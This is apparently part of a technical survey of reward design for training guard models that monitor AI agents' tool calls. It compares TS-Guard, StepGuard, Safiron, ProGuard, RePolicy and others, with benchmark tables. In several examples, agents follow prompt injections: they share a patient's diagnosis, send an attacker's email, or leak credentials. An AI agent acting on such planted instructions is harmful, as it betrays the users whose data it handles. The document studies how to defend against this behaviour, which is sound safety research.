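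The reward also ignores how far off a rating is. The guard model loses a third of the maximum reward whether it rates the theft controversial or safe, although many operators would treat a controversial rating as a reason to stop.

### One advantage for every token

The program adds the three rewards into a single number before GRPO compares the rollouts. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so one mistake can lead to the whole rollout being penalised, including its correct answers.

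Suppose 12 of the 16 rollouts get everything right, and the other four wrongly call the user malicious but are otherwise correct. The rewards are 1 and 2/3, which give advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. In those four, training lowers the probability of the mistake, but also of the correct "yes" on the attack and the correct "unsafe" rating.

Most of this cancels out, because the other 12 rollouts contain the same two correct answers, and their 12 pushes of +0.58 offset the four of −1.73. The remaining pressure is against the answer that differs and the reasoning that led to it. The cancellation is only approximate because the guard's verdict depends on its earlier answers. Once the guard has called the user malicious, training makes it less likely to rate the action unsafe, even though that rating is correct.

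Some indirect evidence suggests that the reward mostly affects the final judgement, as it should. Mou and colleagues measured token-level entropy, which is high when a model is unsure what to write next, in TS-Guard and ShieldAgent-THU, both built on Qwen2.5-7B models. ShieldAgent-THU had low entropy throughout its output, while TS-Guard's entropy fell mainly at the final judgement and stayed higher in the analysis. The two guards also differ in their training data, so the reward may not be the reason.

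### Results on the three test sets

These are the F1 scores in strict mode, where controversial steps count as unsafe. The last row is calculated from the number of steps in each class.

| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 90.16 | 94.76 | 86.18 |
| GPT-4o | 84.80 | 63.03 | 56.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.94 | 38.93 | 72.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (untrained) | 80.17 | 62.96 | 50.47 |
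| Llama Guard 3 | 86.35 | 24.82 | 33.33 |
| Qwen3Guard | 86.27 | 13.62 | 3.23 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 82.63 | 54.44 | 58.91 |
| Safiron | 45.88 | 39.82 | 52.80 |
| Flagging every step | 83.6 | 65.3 | 44.8 |

TS-Guard leads on all three sets, but the leads need to be interpreted differently. On AgentHarm, 72% of the steps count as unsafe, so a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 83.6. TS-Guard's recall of 96.95% and accuracy of 84.81% imply that it flagged about 95 of the 206 safe steps, a false-alarm rate of 46%. The training data may be partly responsible, since only 123 of the 673 steps from AgentAlign, the part with harmful user requests, are safe. AgentHarm's safe steps are also hard to classify. For example, one benign request is to generate an image, turn it into a nature video and post it, which uses the same tools as the request for a fake video of two politicians.

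TS-Guard's lead is largest on ASB, where every other guard scores below one that flags everything. But TS-Guard was trained on ASB steps from other domains, which were labelled by the same rule as the test steps.

AgentDojo is the most informative of the three because none of its steps were in the training data and its attacks misuse ordinary tools. The best comparison is between TS-Guard and the untrained Qwen2.5 model, which received the same prompt with the same three questions. The untrained model caught 99% of the unsafe steps and wrongly flagged about 681 of the 868 safe ones. TS-Guard caught 89% and wrongly flagged about 64. Training lowered recall somewhat but cut false alarms to about a tenth, which is clearly worthwhile for a guard that runs before every tool call.

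Strict mode counts a controversial rating as unsafe, so its scores don't show how TS-Guard uses that rating. Mou and colleagues also report a loose mode that counts it as safe, and TS-Guard's recall on AgentDojo then falls to 52.84%. Since AgentDojo has no controversial labels, the drop comes entirely from the guard's own ratings. Of the 315 unsafe actions it caught in strict mode, it rated 186 unsafe and 129 controversial. It probably learned this from ASB, where many attack-linked calls are labeled controversial. A controversial rating therefore has to trigger an intervention for the guard to be of much use against injections. In loose mode, GPT-4o scores higher than TS-Guard on both AgentHarm and AgentDojo.

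The baselines were old by the time Mou and colleagues published the paper in the Findings of ACL 2026, in July. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 date from 2024, and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3Guard from 2025. More recent general models do better than TS-Guard on the AgentDojo steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, ran several guards on the same data:

| Guard | AgentDojo: unsafe steps caught | AgentDojo: safe steps flagged | AgentHarm: unsafe steps caught | AgentHarm: safe steps flagged |
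|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 88% | 8% | 98% | 48% |
| StepGuard | 99% | 4% | 83% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 8% | 89% | 28% |

Their figures for TS-Guard closely reproduce those in the original paper. However, the guards it competes with have changed, and it no longer leads on AgentDojo. On AgentHarm, it has high recall but also the most false alarms of the four.

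### How well it answers the other two questions

Mou and colleagues also scored the subtasks separately. TS-Guard reached an F1 of 85.31 in detecting whether an AgentHarm request is malicious, compared with 79.38 for GPT-4o and 44.40 for the untrained Qwen2.5 model. It reached 95.00 in detecting whether an ASB action is linked to an attack, compared with 61.74 for GPT-4o and 23.20 for the untrained Qwen2.5 model.

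On ASB, TS-Guard recognised 93.73% of the attack-linked steps and flagged 93.85% of the steps that were not safe. The two figures are close because a call to an attack tool in ASB is both linked to an attack and not safe, so the two labels nearly coincide. This makes the result less informative than it seems. On this part of the training data, the reward comes close to counting the same answer twice, apart from the distinction between controversial and unsafe.

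The untrained model's answers to the questions often disagreed. On the same steps, it flagged 84% of those that were not safe but linked only 14% of the attack steps to an attack. It flagged nearly everything. After training, the verdict and the reason agree on ASB, but this has not been tested on data where the labels diverge, such as when a malicious user's agent also encounters an injection.

### Three rewards against one

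Mou and colleagues mainly test the method by comparing it with a guard trained on the verdict alone. They report that the three-part reward consistently raised F1 and reduced false positives, and they conclude that the richer supervision helps the guard generalise.

The direction of the improvement and the effect on false positives are both plausible. A guard that flags a step whenever the history contains an injection gets the attack question wrong on every harmless step that follows, so it loses another third of its reward. But the comparison appears only in a chart, and neither the text nor the appendix gives the size of the improvement or reports whether it exceeds the variation between training runs.

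A bigger problem is that the two guards differ in two ways. The verdict-only guard predicts only the safety rating, while the three-part guard writes two other answers before its rating and also earns reward for getting them right. Writing the answers could help by itself, because the guard has to consider the user and the attack before giving a verdict. Working through intermediate steps often helps language models in this way.

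Training a guard to write all three answers in the usual order, but rewarding only the verdict, could distinguish between these explanations. If it did as well as TS-Guard, the benefit would come from the output format, and the extra labels would be unnecessary for training. If it did no better than the verdict-only guard, the benefit would come from rewarding the other two answers. The format is not enough without training, since the untrained Qwen2.5 model wrote all three answers and still flagged most of the safe AgentDojo steps.

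So the experiment supports training a guard to answer all three questions, but it is weak evidence that the improvement comes from the two extra rewards. The same paper finds that reinforcement learning alone works better than supervised fine-tuning, but that comparison doesn't test the effect of adding rewards.

### Giving the guard's answers back to the agent

The subtask answers have a second use, whether or not they improved the training. When a guard finds a problem, it usually ends the agent's run, as the open-source guard system LlamaFirewall does. This stops the attack, but it also keeps the agent from finishing the user's task.

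TS-Flow, the framework that Mou and colleagues built around TS-Guard, lets the agent continue. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and TS-Guard reads it together with the history.
2. If TS-Guard finds a risk, TS-Flow withholds the call. In place of the tool's result, the agent receives the guard's rating, its two subtask answers and its analysis, followed by a suggestion to try safer tool calls.
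3. The agent reads this as it would any other observation, and chooses what to do next.

In one recorded ASB run, a user asks for a review of a patient's treatment plan, and a tool result contains a planted request to share another patient's cancer diagnosis. The agent tries to share it. TS-Guard labels the user as not malicious, the agent as under attack, and the action as unsafe. The agent returns to the treatment plan, finds the planted request again in another tool's output, and does not act on it.

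With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were as follows (all in per cent):

| Set-up | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility | ASB, indirect injection: attack success | ASB, indirect injection: utility | AgentHarm: refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.16 | 26.87 | 80.00 | 48.00 | 62.50 |
| LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard | 0.95 | 20.79 | 5.50 | 46.63 | 96.59 |
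| TS-Flow with TS-Guard | 1.16 | 42.78 | 6.19 | 49.01 | 94.32 |

TS-Flow lets through slightly more attacks than stopping the agent does, but on AgentDojo it roughly doubles the number of user tasks completed. The comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also filters the input separately, which may end some runs on its own.

A guard can raise utility above that of an unguarded agent because utility here measures task completion under attack, and an agent that follows an injection often leaves the user's task undone. In one AgentDojo run without a guard, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments, and the agent sends the attacker's email and reports only that it has sent it. Blocking the email gives the agent a chance to return to the summary. The gain therefore depends on how often the agent follows injections when it has no guard. Without a guard, Qwen2.5-14B had an attack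 success rate of only 17.59% on AgentDojo, and its utility was 42.57%, compared with 42.72% with TS-Flow.

The usefulness of the feedback depends on the guard that produces it. When Mou and colleagues used ShieldAgent-THU in TS-Flow, GPT-4o's attack success rate was nearly as low, at 1.35%, but utility fell to 24.86%, below that of the agent with no guard. The feedback also lengthened the agent's context, by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen2.5-14B, although both agents finished in fewer steps. The advantage over blocking was smaller in *HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested four other agents on a different benchmark and found average attack success rates of 51.4% with no defence, 42.3% with TS-Guard and 44.1% with TS-Flow.

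### Full output against the rating alone

To test whether the explanation matters, Mou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-14B with either TS-Guard's full output or only its safety rating as feedback.

| Feedback to the agent | ASB: attack success | ASB: utility | AgentHarm: refusal | AgentHarm: harmful task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no guard) | 86.50 | 52.25 | 42.04 | 34.14 |
| Safety rating only | 26.04 | 52.45 | 79.54 | 11.11 |
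| Full output | 7.00 | 58.12 | 95.45 | 6.83 |

The rating alone accounts for most of the reduction in attack success, but the full output cuts the attack success that remains by almost three quarters. Utility improves only with the full output. Both cases use the same guard model, so the difference must come mainly from how the agent reacts to a warning.

The two subtask answers plausibly explain the gain, because they help the agent choose between opposite reactions. The agent should refuse the task if the user is malicious, but if a third party has planted an instruction, it should ignore that instruction and carry on. With only a rating of "unsafe", the agent has to guess which situation it is in. However, the full output also contains the guard's written analysis, and the experiment didn't test the two answers without it, so some or all of the gain could come from the analysis.

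An agent that acts on these answers is likely to refuse an honest user's task if it is told that the user is malicious. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard answers the request question with a recall of 93.77% and an F1 of 85.31, which imply a precision of about 78%, so more than one in five of its findings that a user is malicious are wrong. Mou and colleagues ran their agents only on AgentHarm's harmful requests, where a refusal can never count as an error. Zheng and colleagues also ran the benign requests, and the agent's completion rate fell from 70.9% to 58.4% with TS-Guard in place.

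## Rewarding the risk category only when the verdict is right

TS-Guard can earn as much reward for identifying why an action is dangerous as for detecting the danger. StepGuard and Safiron, which also name the type of risk, avoid this with a gated reward, in which the guard earns one component only if it has also earned another. Both give credit for naming the right risk only if the verdict is also right.

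### StepGuard's reward

For each step or trajectory, StepGuard gives a verdict and a risk category. The category is one of eight sources of risk, such as an indirect prompt injection or corrupted tool feedback, or a label for no risk. With $y^*$ and $c^*$ as the correct verdict and category, and hats marking the guard's answers, Zheng and colleagues define the reward as

$$r = 0.5\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y^*] + 0.5\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y^*]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{c} = c^*].$$

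The second term is zero whenever the verdict is wrong. An additive version would leave the verdict out of that term and pay 0.5 for the right category in any case. For the proposed forwarding of the bank statement, the two versions compare as follows:

| Verdict | Category | Gated reward | Additive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Indirect prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Malicious user | 0.5 | 0.5 |
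| Safe | Indirect prompt injection | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safe | Malicious user | 0 | 0 |

They differ only in the third row, where the guard notices the planted instruction but still allows the theft. A safe trajectory can also have a risk category, because an agent may encounter an injection and handle it properly. Guards commonly make the opposite mistake on these trajectories, naming the right category but judging the trajectory unsafe.

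In StepGuard's training data, the same injection precedes one unsafe ending and two safe ones. A guard that answers "unsafe, indirect prompt injection" for all three averages 0.67 with the additive reward and 0.33 with the gated one. A guard that judges all three endings correctly but always names the wrong category averages 0.5 with either. Switching from the additive to the gated reward therefore moves the guard that judges what the agent did ahead of the one that raises an alarm at every injection.

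The problem also appears in GRPO, which compares only rollouts for the same input. On either safe ending, the additive reward gives a false alarm with the right category the same score as a correct verdict with the wrong category, so training does not favor one over the other. Giving the verdict more than half the weight would also break the tie, but a false alarm with the right category would still receive some reward.

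With the gate, a right verdict always scores higher than a wrong one, but it can still receive a negative advantage. If six of eight rollouts get both the verdict and the risk category right, one gets only the verdict right, and one gets the verdict wrong, their advantages are +0.54, −0.90 and −2.33, respectively. Training therefore discourages the rollout with the right verdict but the wrong category, though less strongly than the one with the wrong verdict.

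How much the gate helps in practice is unknown. Zheng and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part of the method at a time, on the training data and on Balance-GRPO, their method for balancing errors on safe and unsafe cases. They did not try removing the category component or making it additive, and their main tests score only the verdict. The category may also be easy to guess, since most examples in the pool used to select the training data involve indirect injections.

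### Safiron's reward and harmless plans

For each plan, Safiron returns a decision, a risk type and a short explanation. Huang and colleagues use the same gate, with a special rule for harmless plans:

| Correct label | Guard's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 1 |
| Risky | Risky, right type | 1 |
| Risky | Risky, wrong type | 0.5 |
| Either | Wrong decision | 0 |

A harmless plan has no risk type to name, so the right decision alone earns the full reward. The gate matters less here than in StepGuard, because a guard that makes the wrong decision could name the right risk type only by contradicting itself, for example by calling a plan both harmless and a privacy leak.

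The rule favours harmless verdicts. After supervised fine-tuning, Safiron identified the right risk type for 56.6% of the risky plans it caught, so the average reward for catching one was about 0.78, compared with 1 for clearing a harmless plan. A guard that maximised its expected reward would therefore label a plan risky only if it estimated the chance of risk at above 56%. GRPO removes most of this bias by comparing answers to the same plan. If every rollout that catches a risky plan gives the wrong type, the rewards are 0.5 and 0, which after normalisation produce the same advantages as 1 and 0.

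The results show no drift towards "harmless". Huang and colleagues compared SFT alone with SFT followed by GRPO or by PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. All figures are in per cent:

| Training | Decisions correct | Risky plans caught | Right type, among those caught | Explanation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 95.6 | 93.9 | 56.6 | 50.8 |
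| SFT, then PPO | 95.1 | 96.9 | 62.6 | 53.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 94.9 | 97.3 | 64.6 | 57.0 |

The clearest gain from GRPO was in naming the type of risk, where accuracy rose by eight points. The share of all risky plans that Safiron both caught and named correctly rose from 53% to 63%. Its decisions about whether a plan was risky got slightly worse overall. The test set has 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones, so the figures imply that Safiron caught about 23 more risky plans after GRPO, but that its false alarms rose from about 33 to 67. Safiron seems to have learned more from the reward about types of risk than about whether a plan is risky, which is unsurprising because SFT had left much more room for improvement on the types.

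The mix of training examples had a large effect as well. Changing the ratio of harmless to risky plans from 3:1 to 1:4 raised the detection rate for risky plans by 15 to 20 percentage points, while increasing the data from 2,000 to 10,000 examples often added only 2 to 5. Huang and colleagues settled on 1:4. With this reward, the mix also determines how much the guard can learn about risk types, since only risky plans have a risk type. Training mostly on risky plans could explain some of the extra false alarms.

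They leave the explanation out of the reward because scoring it would require another language model, which they think would take too much compute during reinforcement learning. They also argue that explanations improve anyway as the guard gets better at naming the risk, and the last two columns do rise together. But the explanation score is slightly below the type score for every model they tested, which suggests that an explanation counts only when the type is right. If so, 90% of correctly named risks also had a correct explanation after SFT and 88% did after GRPO, which means the guard learned to name more risks correctly but explained them about as well as before.

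### A separate model for the diagnosis

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the successor to AgentDoG, removes the verdict from the reward. It describes one model that judges whether a finished trajectory is safe and another that diagnoses unsafe trajectories. The diagnosis labels the source of the risk, how the agent failed, and the resulting harm. In the theft, the labels might be an indirect prompt injection, a failure to check what a tool returned, and a loss of privacy.

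Both models undergo SFT, but only the diagnostic model goes on to reinforcement learning. Its reward has a component for each label, worth 1 if the label is right and 0 if not, with a weight of 0.4 for the harm and 0.3 for each of the other two. The components are independent, so a wrong source of risk does not cancel the credit for the right harm. A gate on the written analysis sets all three components to zero if the analysis is missing or trivial. The training algorithm, GDPO, normalises each component separately before adding them.

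This design avoids the tie between a right verdict and a right category because it never scores a rollout on both. It also prevents reinforcement learning on the diagnosis from improving the model that decides whether to raise an alarm.

The diagnostic model, with 4 billion parameters, scores far above the original AgentDoG and GPT-5.4 on the three labels in ATBench (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Source of risk | Failure mode | Harm |
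|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 75.2 | 27.5 | 62.9 |
| Original AgentDoG | 46.8 | 16.5 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6 | 13.5 | 30.2 |

The new version also uses a newer base model and different training data, and the comparison includes no SFT-only version, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the reward. Failure modes remain hard to name even though the reward covers them directly.

*AgentDoG 1.5* also presents a single model that both judges safety and diagnoses risks. On ATBench it gave the right verdict for 78.4% of trajectories, compared with 72.4% for the model that only judges safety. On R-Judge it did slightly worse, at 90.4% against 92.2%. The paper suggests that learning to diagnose a risk is a useful intermediate step towards the verdict. The ATBench result supports teaching a guard to diagnose risks, but not necessarily rewarding it for doing so, because the paper describes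 reinforcement learning only for the separate diagnostic model. The combined model was also poor at diagnosis, where it scored 24.1% on the source of risk, and had not been carefully tuned for that task.

### Credit for a near miss

StepGuard's categories include direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and injection through a tool's description. If the guard flags the theft but places the injection in the tool's description, it scores 0.5, the same as if it had attributed the theft to the user. Placing the injection in the tool's description is much closer to the truth and would be more useful to someone investigating the incident. A reward could instead give partial credit for related categories.

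*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard for ordinary content, rather than agent trajectories, to check text and images against a list of safety categories in its prompt. The researchers randomly removed categories from the list during training. The guard had to determine whether any remaining category fitted the unsafe content and, if none did, generate a name for the missing category.

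The reward adds up to 1 for the verdict on the user's query, up to 1 for the verdict on the response, and up to 1 for the category. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. The category component works as follows:

1. If the content is safe, or the guard is wrong about whether a listed category fits, it earns 0.
2. If a listed category fits and the guard recognises this, it earns 0.5, plus another 0.5 for choosing the right one.
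3. If no listed category fits and the guard recognises this, it earns 0.5, plus up to 0.5 depending on how close its invented name is to the correct one.

A separate model measures closeness by turning the invented name into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing it with those of several synonyms for the correct category. For private data leakage, the synonyms include "Sensitive Information Disclosure" and "Personal Data Exposure". If $m$ is the highest similarity to any synonym and $a$ is the average, the additional credit is

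$$s = \max\left\{\frac{m - 0.7}{0.6},\ \frac{a - 0.6}{0.8},\ 0\right\}.$$

An exact match with a synonym has $m = 1$ and earns the full 0.5. A name with $m = 0.85$ and $a = 0.70$ earns 0.25, for a category score of 0.75. The threshold for the average is lower, so a roughly correct guess can earn a little credit even if it is not close to any one synonym. All eight rollouts might invent different wrong names, and this partial credit can keep them from tying so that the guard learns from the best of them.

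To test the similarity measure, Yu and colleagues showed experts pairs of invented names whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and asked which name fitted the category better. The experts chose the higher-scoring name more than 80% of the time in every category. Similarity is therefore a reasonable guide when scores differ by that much, but the test didn't cover smaller differences.

ProGuard was better at noticing that a category was missing than at naming it. With half the categories removed from the list, the 7-billion-parameter version detected content outside the list with an F1 of 57 to 68 on seven test sets, compared with 15 to 43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The names it invented averaged 6 to 33 out of 100, while Gemini's averaged 4 to 36. The test scored names with the same similarity formula as the training reward, which should have favoured ProGuard.

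Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, took a simpler approach to moderating prompts and responses. Their guard receives a list of policies, gives a verdict and names the category that applies, using "not applicable" for safe content. The reward is

$$R = R_f\,(\alpha_1 R_s + \alpha_2 R_c), \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1,$$

where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are 1 for the right verdict and the right category, and 0 otherwise. The format score $R_f$ is 1 for a well-formed answer, 0.5 if the answer is well formed but too long relative to its reasoning, and 0 if it breaks a format rule. A nearly right category earns no more than an absurd one, so the only partial credit comes from getting one component right, or from a format score of 0.5.

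This reward gives credit only if the format is correct, but it adds the scores for the verdict and the category without requiring the verdict to be right. This is less risky than it would be for StepGuard, because safe content always has the category "not applicable", so a guard can combine a wrong verdict with the right category only by giving an inconsistent answer. Fixed rules can score every part of this reward, whereas ProGuard's reward needs a similarity model and a hand-written list of synonyms. For an agent guard with a short, fixed list of risks, a table that gives partial credit for related categories would probably be enough, although none of these agent guards uses one.

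### What happens when the verdict is usually wrong

Gating the category reward on the verdict has a drawback early in training. If all eight rollouts judge an attack safe, each scores 0, even if some correctly identify the injection. With an additive reward, the guard would still learn something about the category.

Training also can't teach the category when only one of eight rollouts has the right verdict. That rollout's reward is 1 if its category is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, and the other seven rewards are 0. Its advantage is +2.65 in both cases, so training reinforces a wrong category as strongly as a right one.

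To learn which category is better, the guard needs a group that contains right verdicts with both right and wrong categories. Suppose that half of all right verdicts come with the right category, and that the eight rollouts are independent. The share of groups that provide this comparison is then:

| Chance of a right verdict | Groups that compare categories |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% |
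| 90% | 98% |

SFT helps because it trains the guard on complete example answers, including the category, even when the guard could not have produced the right verdict itself. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned StepGuard first, then used another 4,000 examples for reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, SFT raised the base model's accuracy from 46% to 82% on one part of ATBench and from 50% to 77% on another. After SFT, most answers have the right verdict and can therefore earn the category reward.

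Safiron was in an even better position to learn from the reward for the risk type when its reinforcement learning began. Its test-set results after SFT imply about 74 wrong decisions and 273 risky plans that it caught but assigned to the wrong type. In nearly four in five of its mistakes, it had therefore already earned the half of the reward for a correct decision and could learn from the half for the correct type.

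Experiments with GSPR suggest that SFT can help even without a gate on the verdict. Li and colleagues trained two base models with different rewards, with and without SFT on 1,383 examples. The table gives accuracy on the verdict and then on the category, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.3 / 42.0 | 83.9 / 72.1 |
| Verdict reward only | 85.5 / 67.3 | 84.4 / 66.0 |
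| Verdict and category rewards, no SFT | 82.3 / 54.1 | 84.1 / 74.0 |
| Verdict and category rewards, after SFT | 85.7 / 78.3 | 86.4 / 77.9 |

Without SFT, adding the category reward to the verdict reward helped Qwen3-8B name categories but made Qwen2.5-7B worse at it, and neither model's verdicts improved. With SFT first, adding it improved both category naming and verdicts in both models. The runs with a category reward also had extra format rules, so the category reward alone does not explain these differences. Still, the model that started out worse at naming categories gained much more from SFT, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning needs a model that already gets some answers right.

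ProGuard shows that SFT is not always necessary. Yu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning alone and compared it with a version that first had SFT on 2,000 examples. Neither was better across all five tasks, and the version without SFT averaged 52 tokens of reasoning, compared with 114 for the other. However, ProGuard's reward did not depend on a single correct verdict, so a guard trained with it could learn from partly right answers that StepGuard's reward would score as zero.

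Even after SFT, the guard will misjudge some attacks nearly every time, so it will rarely earn the category reward on them. An additive reward would at least encourage the guard to notice the injection, which might eventually lead it to the right verdict. But it would also give half the reward to a guard that notices the injection and still allows the bank statement to be sent.

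## Rewarding the choice of a safety policy before the verdict

TS-Guard, StepGuard and Safiron each learn a single standard of what is unsafe, fixed by their training labels, but operators have different standards. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying alcohol, which an agent may do on an ordinary shopping site but not in a workplace purchasing system. In the inbox example, one firm might let its agent send bank statements to an accountant, while another wants the user to confirm every financial document that leaves the company. The rules can also depend on the country or the user's permissions, and they change over time, so retraining a guard for every change would be impractical.

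An operator can instead put the rules in the guard's input. If the rulebook is long, the guard must first work out which rules apply to the case. RePolicy (August 2026, since revised) makes this selection a separate step and rewards it.

### Looking up a policy

RePolicy judges finished trajectories. Along with the trajectory, it receives a list of candidate policies, but only their identifiers, titles and short descriptions of scope. It then proceeds as follows:

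1. The guard calls a lookup tool and names the policies it wants. It can make one call, for at most five policies.
2. The tool returns the full text of those policies.
3. The guard writes a rationale that applies the text to the trajectory, and gives its verdict.

In symbols, with $\tau$ as the trajectory and $\mathcal{P}$ as the list of candidates,

$$\hat{p} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau, \mathcal{P}), \qquad (\hat{r}, \hat{y}) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau, \mathcal{P}, \hat{p}, c(\hat{p})),$$

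where $\hat{p}$ is the policy the guard selects, $c(\hat{p})$ is its full text, $\hat{r}$ is the rationale and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict.

In an example from *RePolicy*, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a company database. The agent reads a file of credentials and emails them to an outside contractor without asking the user. Policies on file operations and on external messages both look relevant. The guard retrieves the one on external messages, which requires the user to authorise the recipient and to confirm explicitly before any credentials leave the organisation. It then labels the trajectory unsafe. The lookup call also records which rules the guard consulted, which helps anyone reviewing the decision.

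### What earns reward

RePolicy starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. It first goes through SFT on 5,000 examples from PolicyTraj-20K, then GRPO on another 14,425, with 16 rollouts for each. The reward has three parts:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{pol}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{acc}}.$$

Each reward component is 1 or 0. $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the rollout contains a valid lookup call followed by a well-formed answer, and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the verdict is right. $R_{\text{pol}}$ is 1 if the guard selects the policy that the dataset assigns to the trajectory (the reference policy). The paper defines $R_{\text{pol}}$ as though the guard selected a single policy, but by the end of training the guard retrieves about three at a time, so the reward must in practice count a call as correct if the reference policy is among them.

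For the leaked credentials, correctly formatted answers earn the following:

| Reference policy retrieved? | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unsafe | 1 |
| No | Unsafe | 0.7 |
| Yes | Safe | 0.4 |
| No | Safe | 0.1 |

This reward is additive, like TS-Guard's, but the verdict carries more than half the weight. A right verdict therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, even without the gate that StepGuard uses. As with other additive rewards, the guard can also learn from a trajectory that it misjudges every time. If the guard calls the leak safe in all 16 rollouts, training still favours the rollouts that retrieved the right policy, which also reinforces their wrong verdict.

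The reward does not cover the rationale. A guard that retrieves the right policy, ignores its text and guesses the verdict correctly gets the full reward. The guard also earns nothing for naming the clauses that the agent violated. *RePolicy* acknowledges that its rewards do not establish whether the rationale follows from the policy.

### Shuffled lists and decoy policies

During reinforcement learning, each trajectory comes with 15 to 35 candidate policies, 28.9 on average, of which about 9.2 are invented decoys.

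Shuffling and renumbering the list stops the guard from choosing a policy by its position or identifier. Varying the distractors stops it from identifying the correct policy by the others that appear beside it. Because most of the listed policies are irrelevant, the guard also can't treat a policy as applicable just because the operator supplied it.

The guard could also take the shortcut of recognising real policies by their titles and ignoring everything else, because a decoy is never the right answer in training and the released library has only 30 real policies. It selected decoys less than 1% of the time throughout reinforcement learning, which may mean that it reads the scope descriptions carefully, or only that it knows the 30 titles. A guard that relies on familiar titles might treat an operator's new policy as a decoy. Testing the guard with applicable policies that were never the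 reference in training would settle the question.

The guard retrieved the reference policy for about 94.4% of trajectories after SFT and 98.5% by the end of reinforcement learning. Most of the skill therefore came from SFT, and part of the later rise may come from retrieving more policies in each call.

### Training without the selection step

*RePolicy* compares the full method with two variants. The scores are F1 for detecting unsafe trajectories, averaged over six test sets:

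| Training | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.15 |
| No shuffling or decoys | 87.47 |
| No policy selection | 85.83 |

Removing the shuffling and decoys lowers the score by 0.68 points. The drop is small, but the score fell on all six test sets, so the shuffling and decoys probably help a little. According to a note under the ablation table, values marked with a dagger are provisional until a final run, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

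The 2.3-point gap for policy selection is larger but harder to interpret, because the variant without selection makes no lookup call. It loses the step of choosing a policy and the policy text that the call would have returned, as well as the reward for choosing correctly. Near the end of training, its answers are about 600 tokens long, compared with 2,500 for the full method, though retrieved text may account for some of the difference. The experiment supports the whole procedure of selecting and reading a policy, but it can't show that rewarding the selection helps. A guard that looked up policies but earned reward only for its format and verdict might have done just as well.

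After SFT alone, which includes the lookup step, the guard averaged 86.95. This is higher than the variant trained with reinforcement learning but without the lookup, which suggests that the reward is not the whole explanation. Keeping the lookup call and setting the weight of $R_{\text{pol}}$ to zero would isolate the effect of the reward. The comparison of TS-Guard with a verdict-only guard also fails to isolate it.

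The gap is also concentrated in two of the six test sets. It is 5.9 points on AgentHazard, which contains harmful tasks broken into steps that may each look innocent, and 4.4 points on OpenAgentSafety, a set of 289 trajectories from agents using real tools. On the other four, it averages about 0.9 points. All 2,653 trajectories in AgentHazard are unsafe, so a guard could get a perfect F1 there by flagging everything.

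The validation set includes safe trajectories, and the results on it are some evidence that the full method does not simply raise more alarms. The full method judged 89.8% of the validation examples correctly, with 3.0% false alarms and 6.8% missed. The variant without selection judged 87.8% correctly, with 5.0% false alarms and 7.2% missed. On a set of 500 examples, the full method therefore had about ten fewer false alarms and two fewer missed cases.

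RePolicy also reached the variant's final validation reward in about 100 steps, while the variant needed 350. But RePolicy's rollouts were several times as long, so the reduction in computation was much smaller than the reduction in steps.

### How many policies to offer

As the number of candidate policies at test time increased from 10 to 50, the average F1 improved and then levelled off, while the guard chose the reference policy less often. F1 was about 4.6 points lower with 10 candidates than with 30 on AgentHazard, and 3.2 points lower on OpenAgentSafety. On the other four test sets, F1 stayed within about one point.

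A longer list probably helps because it is more likely to contain a policy that fits the case, but hurts because it offers more ways to choose wrongly. The released library has only 30 policies, so it is unclear what the lists of 50 contained. If the additional policies were decoys, they could not have improved coverage, and the levelling off would be unsurprising.

Detection held up while selection got worse, which suggests that the guard can often reach the right verdict without selecting the reference policy. Another policy may contain similar requirements, or the danger may be obvious from the trajectory. In either case, selection accuracy is not a good guide to verdict accuracy. A large company could also have far more than 50 policies, and the guard would then probably need a search system to shorten the list first.

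### Missing, overlapping and conflicting policies

Every training example includes a policy that applies, so RePolicy never learns to report that none does. The format reward also requires a valid lookup call. If an operator's rules don't cover posting to social media, for example, the guard will still tend to retrieve a policy and may judge the post by one meant for email. ProGuard, the content guard that learned to notice when a category was missing from its list, points to a possible remedy. The trainer could remove the reference policy from some lists and reward the guard for reporting that no policy applies.

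Overlapping policies are less of a problem, because the guard can retrieve several at once. If policies on outgoing messages and financial records both cover the bank statement, the guard can read both and still earn the reward. But only one counts as the reference, so the guard earns nothing extra for retrieving the other. It could therefore miss a requirement that appears only in the other policy and still earn the full reward for selection.

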